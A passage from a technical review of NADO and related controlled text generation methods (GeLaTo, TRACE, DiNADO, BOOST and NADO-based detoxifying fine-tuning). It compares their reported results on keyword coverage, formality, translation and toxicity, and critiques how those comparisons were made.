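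GeLaTo's advantage in sentence quality is less clear than its advantage in meeting the constraint. It used beam search with up to 128 candidates and picked the one to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability, so some of the BLEU gain may come from more searching. With 128 candidates and a keyword-trained base model, it took 50 to 128 seconds per sentence, compared with 9 to 34 for GPT-2 alone. Human raters gave GeLaTo an overall score of 2.60, NADO 2.54 and the fine-tuned GPT-2 2.28. They rated NADO very slightly higher than GeLaTo on sentence quality and plausibility.

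Zhang, Dang and colleagues also object that NADO needs a new auxiliary model for each type of constraint. The network takes keywords as input, so a new set of keywords doesn't require a new model, but they say that switching to ten keywords would. Zhang, Kung and colleagues add that users must carefully curate training data for each new family of constraints. This criticism is unfair because NADO generates its own data, but the user still has to run the sampling and training each time.

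An HMM needs training only once for each base model. For GPT-2 Large, Weng and colleagues report 18 hours of sampling and two hours of training on a single GPU. A user who wants to impose many different rules on one model would soon make up that time.

### Attributes that no rule defines

The best argument for NADO is that it needs only a judgment of the finished text. A classifier can judge whether a sentence is formal, but no one could realistically write an automaton for formality. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier HMM methods don't readily extend to style, safety or persona, which they designed TRACE to handle.

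TRACE gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies the weights of the tokens in a text to estimate the probability that the text has the attribute. If swear words have a weight of 0.5 and all other words have a weight of 1, a text with two swear words scores 0.25. Because the score is a product, the program can compute its expected value over all the HMM's continuations with the same kind of backward calculation.

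Fitting the weights takes about ten seconds for a large training set. Weng and colleagues also fitted weights for 76 characters, including Abraham Lincoln and Thor. Each character took about three seconds and roughly 300 questions and answers. A NADO user would have to sample from the base model and train a neural network for each character.

TRACE also prevented toxic text well. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 25.4% with GPT-2 Large to 2.6% with TRACE, and to 1.6% with a stronger setting. The paper lists DExperts at 12.8%, but it took that figure from the original DExperts study, in which uncontrolled GPT-2 Large scored 52%. It is fairer to compare each method with the baseline from its own study. By that measure, DExperts reduced the chance roughly fourfold and TRACE tenfold, or sixteenfold with the stronger setting. Weng and colleagues did not test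 NADO.

TRACE is fast because its classifier is crude. The classifier ignores word order, and since no weight exceeds 1, no word can offset another's low weight. A sentence that quotes an insult in order to condemn it therefore scores no better than the insult alone. Weng and colleagues tested how closely this classifier and a neural one matched the toxicity scores. The cross-entropy loss was 0.386 for TRACE's classifier and 0.007 for the neural one.

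NADO's network could in principle learn distinctions that depend on context, as long as the oracle makes them, but the 2022 experiments don't show that it does. Formality was the only abstract attribute tested, and a weight for each token could capture many of the corrections the paper describes, such as removing "uh".

Translation is a better argument for NADO, because an ordinary HMM trained only on a translation model's output has no access to the Spanish sentence and can't tell which continuations are plausible translations. LTLA might solve this, because the base model's representation of the prefix also reflects the Spanish sentence. Yidou-Weng and colleagues have used LTLA to reduce toxicity in image captioning, where the model has to take account of a picture, but they did not test translation.

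### Retests by other researchers

*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) ran 12 systems on the same data and scored them the same way, but did not include NADO, FUDGE or any of the HMM methods. Its main search covered the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers that doesn't cover NeurIPS, where NADO appeared.

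Lorandi and Belz did retest three methods related to NADO, GeDi, DExperts and PPLM, on making text positive or negative. DExperts originally scored 95.4% on a set of neutral prompts, but 50.5% in the retest. A model with no control would score about the same when half the targets are positive and half negative, so a fault in the new set-up is as plausible as a flaw in the method. PPLM scored 82.2%, slightly better than the 78.8% in its original paper. Of the eight scores that Lorandi and Belz could compare with published ones, five were lower in the retest.

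Their keyword tests show how much the choice of measure can matter. BOLT, which adjusts the model's token scores, included at least one required word in 99.0% of texts but all the required words in only 26.7%. The gap between NADO's coverage and success rate is much smaller, but both NADO figures come from teams that included Peng.

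## How have later versions changed NADO?

Sidi Lu and Nanyun Peng, two of NADO's creators, later changed how the auxiliary model represents the success probability. The other two, Tao Meng and Kai-Wei Chang, used NADO to retrain the base model.

### Combining several requirements

In June 2023, Lu, Zhao and colleagues released NADO++, the first version of the paper that became *DiNADO*. It included a way to combine auxiliary models trained for separate requirements. At each step, the program multiplies the base model's probability for a token by every auxiliary model's estimate of R.

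Multiplying the separate chances of meeting each requirement gives the correct chance of meeting them all if the requirements are independent given the prefix. Independence over whole texts isn't enough. Suppose a sentence must contain "coffee" and "tea", and the prefix is "She ordered". If the next token is "a", half the continuations mention only coffee and the other half only tea. If it is "both", 30% continue "both coffee and tea" and the rest mention neither drink. The products are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "a" and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for "both", while the true chances of success are 0 and 0.3. If the base model finds the two tokens equally likely, multiplying gives "a", which always fails, a 74% chance of being chosen.

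Errors multiply too. If five auxiliary models are each off by up to 10%, their product can be off by 61%.

NADO++ tries to relax the independence assumption by stacking the auxiliary models. Each layer receives the internal representation modified by the previous layer, so it can account for the requirements already handled. Lu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of this isn't entirely rigorous. They tested two stacked versions on CommonGen, using Google's text-to-text model T5-Large as the base. The "static" version has one layer for the required words and another for common sense. The "dynamic" version has a layer for each required word, on top of a base model that isn't given those words.

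| Method | BLEU | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5-Large | 32.8 | 92.3% |
| NADO | 34.1 | 96.7% |
| NADO++, one layer | 36.7 | 97.1% |
| NADO++, static | 38.4 | 96.7% |
| NADO++, dynamic | 39.9 | 98.2% |
| Plain multiplication | 16.4 | 45.7% |

The very poor results from plain multiplication clearly show that required words aren't independent in practice. The case for stacking is less certain because the dynamic version used full T5-Large layers, so some of its advantage may come from its size. The 2024 version of the paper leaves out the composition method and these experiments.

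Another way to combine requirements is to multiply the oracles' outputs before training, so that a single auxiliary model learns the chance of meeting all the requirements. This doesn't assume the requirements are independent, but each new combination needs its own training run. *BOOST* (Tian, Zhang and Peng, 2023) did this with a keyword check and a common-sense scorer. The scorer extracts claims from a sentence, such as "a driller is used for drilling a hole", and compares them with the output of a model trained on common-sense knowledge.

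The scorer gives a grade instead of a yes or no, so R becomes the expected grade. The steered model then scales each text's base-model probability in proportion to its grade, instead of excluding bad texts. For example, the scaling factor for a text graded 0.6 is twice that for one graded 0.3.

Given "ant", "eat" and "telephone", NADO with only the keyword check produced "The ant was eating the phone as if it were a delicious snack". With both oracles it produced "An ant eating a dead fly on the telephone". For GPT-2 Large on CommonGen, both versions had 96.1% coverage, but adding the second oracle raised human ratings of common sense from 2.38 to 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4. Tian and colleagues also found that BLEU mostly tracked coverage and had almost no correlation with ratings of common sense (−0.08) or overall preference (0.04). This is a reason for caution about the BLEU gains in later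 papers, including DiNADO's.

### Separating the scale of R from its shape

The version that Lu, Zhao and colleagues presented at the ICML 2024 conference starts from an ambiguity in the warm-up stage. Multiplying all the estimates at one step by the same number doesn't change the output, because NADO rescales the products to sum to one. In the earlier two-token example, R is 0.1 after "a" and 0.5 after "b", but estimates of 0.02 and 0.1 would give the same text.

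In the main training stage, the oracle's labels determine the scale of the estimates. Warm-up only raises the likelihood of good texts under the combined model, so infinitely many scalings of the estimates fit equally well. This alone shouldn't make the warmed-up model write worse, since all those scalings produce the same text, but it could plausibly leave the main stage to start from badly scaled estimates.

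DiNADO, short for norm-Disentangled NADO, splits the estimate in two:

R(prefix + token) = β(prefix) · r(token | prefix).

Here r gives the relative values of the possible next tokens, with a fixed total or maximum, and β sets the overall scale. If r must sum to one, the example gives r = 1/6 for "a", r = 5/6 for "b" and β = 0.6. Because generation uses only r, warm-up trains r and leaves β untrained.

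DiNADO-Hard, one of three variants, estimates the chance of success at the start and then calculates every later β so that forward consistency holds exactly. It needs no consistency penalty, and in theory it should have the tighter error bound, but it scored lower on BLEU than the original NADO. Lu, Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the first estimate, which carry through the whole text. If the auxiliary model puts the chance at the start at 0.6 instead of 0.26, and r is right, every later estimate is 2.3 times too high. The estimate for the finished text "bb" is then 2.3, which is impossible for a probability. The wrong scale wouldn't affect the output by itself, but training would presumably distort r to compensate.

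DiNADO-Soft lets the auxiliary model estimate β separately at each step and keeps the penalty. The penalty stayed below 0.5 throughout training, whereas with the original NADO it first rose and then slowly fell to that level.

DiNADO-Merge has no separate auxiliary model. It fine-tunes the base model with LoRA, which trains a small set of adjustments to the weights, and computes r from the ratios of the fine-tuned model's token probabilities to the original model's. In the example, the ideal first-token probabilities are 0.23 and 0.77, and the base model's are 0.6 and 0.4, so the ratios are 0.385 and 1.92. Scaled so that the larger is 1, they become 0.2 and 1, and multiplying by a β of 0.5 gives the correct values of R, 0.1 and 0.5. Training adjusts the weights until these implied values match the oracle's outputs.

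The changed model then runs alone, as fast as the original. But this gives up one of NADO's main advantages, a frozen base model. The user needs access to the weights, and each requirement needs its own set of adjustments.

### Results for DiNADO

Lu, Zhao and colleagues report these scores for GPT-2 Large on the CommonGen development set. Reranking means generating several candidates and keeping the best one.

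| Method | BLEU | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 27.6 | 87.4% |
| NADO | 30.8 | 97.6% |
| DiNADO-Hard | 28.9 | 97.7% |
| DiNADO-Soft | 31.6 | 98.6% |
| DiNADO-Merge | 34.3 | 98.5% |
| DiNADO-Merge, no reranking | 32.3 | 98.4% |
| GeLaTo | 34.0 | 100% |
| GeLaTo, no reranking | 32.5 | 100% |

The paper calls Merge the state of the art, but it beats GeLaTo by 0.3 BLEU points with reranking and trails it by 0.2 without. GeLaTo also includes every keyword. The comparison between Soft and NADO isn't quite fair either, because Soft was trained on 64 samples per set of keywords and NADO on 32. With 32 samples, Soft scored 31.3 BLEU and 97.9% keyword coverage, which reduces its advantage over NADO to about half a BLEU point.

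The CommonGen test server had closed, so Lu, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write new reference sentences for the test set. Scores against these references measure how closely a model's sentences resemble GPT-4's. They aren't comparable with the older methods' scores, which used human references, although the results table lists both in the same column.

The gain in formal translation was clearer. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, NADO scored 20.8 BLEU and 0.53 for formality. Soft scored 21.1 and 0.59, and the best version of Merge, which retrained all the weights, scored 21.6 and 0.60. The original NADO had beaten FUDGE by at most 0.03 in formality, so Soft's further gain of 0.06 is substantial. But the oracle again came from the earlier formality work, so the concern about superficial corrections remains.

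### Fewer samples, and the problem of rare success

DiNADO also uses its samples more efficiently. Suppose the base model gives one text a probability of 0.3 and another 0.01. In four samples, the first text appears three times and the second once. Weighting the texts by how often they were sampled gives 75% and 25%. Lu, Zhao and colleagues instead keep one copy of each distinct text and weight it by the base model's probability, which gives 97% and 3%. The table shows development-set BLEU and coverage for different numbers of samples per set of keywords.

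| Samples | NADO | Soft, no reweighting | Soft, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.1 / 87.4% | 26.6 / 92.7% | 28.6 / 96.7% |
| 8 | 27.4 / 91.3% | 28.8 / 94.5% | 30.6 / 96.6% |
| 32 | 30.8 / 97.6% | 30.9 / 97.1% | 31.3 / 97.9% |

Lu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that four samples are enough to avoid a significant loss of performance. This is true of coverage, but BLEU is 2.7 points lower with four samples than with 32. With eight samples, their version comes close to the original NADO's results with 32. With four samples, splitting R accounts for 1.5 points of the 3.5-point gain in BLEU and 5.3 points of the 9.3-point gain in coverage, and the reweighting accounts for the rest. With 32 samples and no reweighting, splitting R makes almost no difference.

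They also give a theoretical reason why NADO trains badly when success is rare. The gradient, which tells training how to change the estimate R̂, is

(R̂ − C) / (R̂(1 − R̂)).

If R̂ is 0.001 and the text passes, the gradient is −1,000. The paper shows that the gradient's variance is at least μ/δ² − α², where μ is the chance that the estimate is within δ of the wrong verdict and α is an upper bound on the size of the average gradient. If μ stays fixed, the variance grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

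But μ doesn't stay fixed. If the estimate of 0.001 is right, only one text in 1,000 passes on average, so the bound grows like 1/δ instead of 1/δ². The bound also concerns the gradient with respect to R̂, whereas training changes the network's weights. Networks usually produce a probability by passing a number called a logit through a sigmoid function, whose slope is R̂(1 − R̂). This slope cancels the denominator, so the gradient at the logit is R̂ − C, which lies between −1 and 1.

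Rare success is still a problem because the gradient's noise is large compared with its signal. Suppose the pass rate R is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.002. The average gradient at the logit is 0.001, but the standard deviation for a single sample is 0.032, so it takes about 1,000 samples to average the noise down to the size of the signal. At that pass rate, a set of 32 samples usually contains no successes, and a set of four contains none 99.6% of the time.

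Reweighting can't fix this problem, since it only changes the weights of texts already in the sample. Steering the sampling towards success, as the 2022 paper did, addresses it more directly. The CommonGen experiments don't test for the problem, because a base model that already covers 87.4% of the required words must succeed fairly often.

### Models that already follow instructions

Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, can attempt the CommonGen task when asked, whereas GPT-2 had to be fine-tuned for it. Lu, Zhao and colleagues compared instructing Flan-T5 Large alone with adding an auxiliary model that had been through warm-up only. Instruction alone scored 34.5 BLEU and 95.8% coverage. When the auxiliary model consisted of extra layers on top of the base model, the original design scored 32.9 and 92.8%, and DiNADO's scored 31.7 and 93.4%. A separate small T5 as the auxiliary model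 did better, with 33.8 and 96.2% for DiNADO, but its BLEU was still below that of instruction alone. Only Merge beat instruction alone on both measures, with 34.7 and 96.5%.

The added layers may have hurt performance because they had not yet learned from the oracle. In the BOOST experiments, full NADO training with the keyword check raised Flan-T5 Large's coverage from 84.6% to 93.7% and its BLEU from 17.5 to 26.0, and human ratings also rose. NADO also raised the coverage of Alpaca-7B, a larger instruction-tuned model, from 90.4% to 95.3% without any examples in the prompt.

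However, Flan-T5 with full NADO training scored lower on both measures in the BOOST paper than plain Flan-T5 did in the DiNADO paper. The two papers' set-ups differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of prompt and sampling method can matter as much as NADO does.

### Using NADO to retrain the model

In October 2024, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues made NADO part of a fine-tuning method. Each round samples texts from the current model and labels them with the oracle. An auxiliary model then learns R from those labels, which gives an estimate of the target distribution q*. Finally, the base model trains on ordinary text, with a penalty for differing from that estimate. The next round starts from the improved model, so the target is closer and, in principle, easier to estimate.

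A parallel version runs these three steps at once, each using the previous round's results, and is about three times as fast as the sequential version.

They tested the method on making Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, less toxic. For prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, they used Perspective API, an online service, to score the model's continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. For ToxiGen, a dataset about implicit hate speech, they measured the share of outputs that a classifier labeled toxic.

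| Method | Average Perspective score | Toxic on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B alone | 0.315 | 23.0% |
| NADO | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 12.3% |
| New method, sequential | 0.259 | 11.0% |
| New method, parallel | 0.261 | 10.9% |

NADO reduced toxicity but fell far short of its target distribution, q*. The oracle rejected every text with a Perspective score above 0.1, so the average score under q* could be at most 0.1, but NADO's average was 0.289. On ToxiGen, q* would produce no toxic outputs, but 14.4% of NADO's outputs were toxic. The new method came closer to the target, though not by much on the Perspective measure. It outperformed reinforcement learning by a small margin, and all the trained methods learned from the same scorers used to evaluate them.

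Retraining a model to avoid toxicity can also make it worse at other tasks. In another experiment, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues mixed ToxiGen with Wikipedia text. An "adaptive" version of their method penalizes differences from the original model, instead of from q*, on the Wikipedia text. They then tested Llama-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on four tests of common-sense reasoning.

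| Method | Toxic on ToxiGen | MMLU | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B alone | 23.0% | 35.1 | 75.6 |
| Removing toxic training text | 21.9% | 34.6 | 75.1 |
| NADO | 16.8% | 31.1 | 71.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 33.6 | 73.2 |
| New method, not adaptive | 13.6% | 30.4 | 71.9 |
| New method, adaptive | 14.2% | 33.9 | 73.6 |

The adaptive version beat reinforcement learning on all three measures, and did so again with another model, Falcon-7B. NADO unexpectedly lost four points on MMLU. Exam answers are rarely toxic, so R should be nearly the same for all of them and have little effect on which one the model chooses. The loss probably occurred because the auxiliary model, trained only on ToxiGen samples, made poor estimates on other kinds of text. If so, freezing the base model isn't enough to preserve the system's abilities.

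Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues also wanted a model that could recognize toxic language without producing more of it. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on labelled comments and scored how well it ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, with 1 being a perfect score. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this score from 0.910 to 0.966, but also raised the toxicity of the model's own text from 0.315 to 0.344. Their method reached 0.959 and lowered toxicity to 0.288. They write that generic fine-tuning can't do this, but the advantage looks smaller when their method is compared with training only on the answers, and not on the comments themselves, which gave the best recognition score, 0.972, and left toxicity at 0.314.

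### Bias and alignment

In 2022, Meng and colleagues suggested that NADO could eventually be used to reduce gender and racial bias, given a suitable oracle. Detoxification is the closest that work on NADO has come to this. Reducing bias would be harder, because bias often shows only across many texts. A sentence about a woman who works as a babysitter is unobjectionable, but a model that nearly always gives women such jobs is biased. An oracle that judges one text at a time can't detect this bias. NADO's formula for soft requirements could set how often a kind of text appears, but the detoxification experiments didn't use it.

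In 2024, Lu, Zhao and colleagues presented DiNADO as an alternative route to "alignment and superalignment" of language models. Alignment means making models act in line with human preferences, and superalignment extends this to models more capable than the people supervising them. They suggest that feedback from smaller models, or from comparing a model with its earlier versions, could guide a larger one. In their experiments, a small network did steer a larger model, but the feedback came from a keyword check or a formality classifier. Neither resembles judging work that the supervisor can't fully understand.

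The method can also promote harmful attributes as well as desirable ones. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues warn that someone could reverse a toxicity oracle and train a model to be more toxic.

More recent research on controlled generation tends to cite NADO as background instead of building on it. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) groups it with GeDi and FUDGE as methods that train a neural classifier to steer generation but can't guarantee that the output meets the requirement. The paper also describes sequential Monte Carlo, an alternative that keeps many weighted partial texts at once and repeatedly resamples them. This method's output approaches the target distribution as the number of partial texts grows, whereas NADO's accuracy depends on how well one network has learned R.
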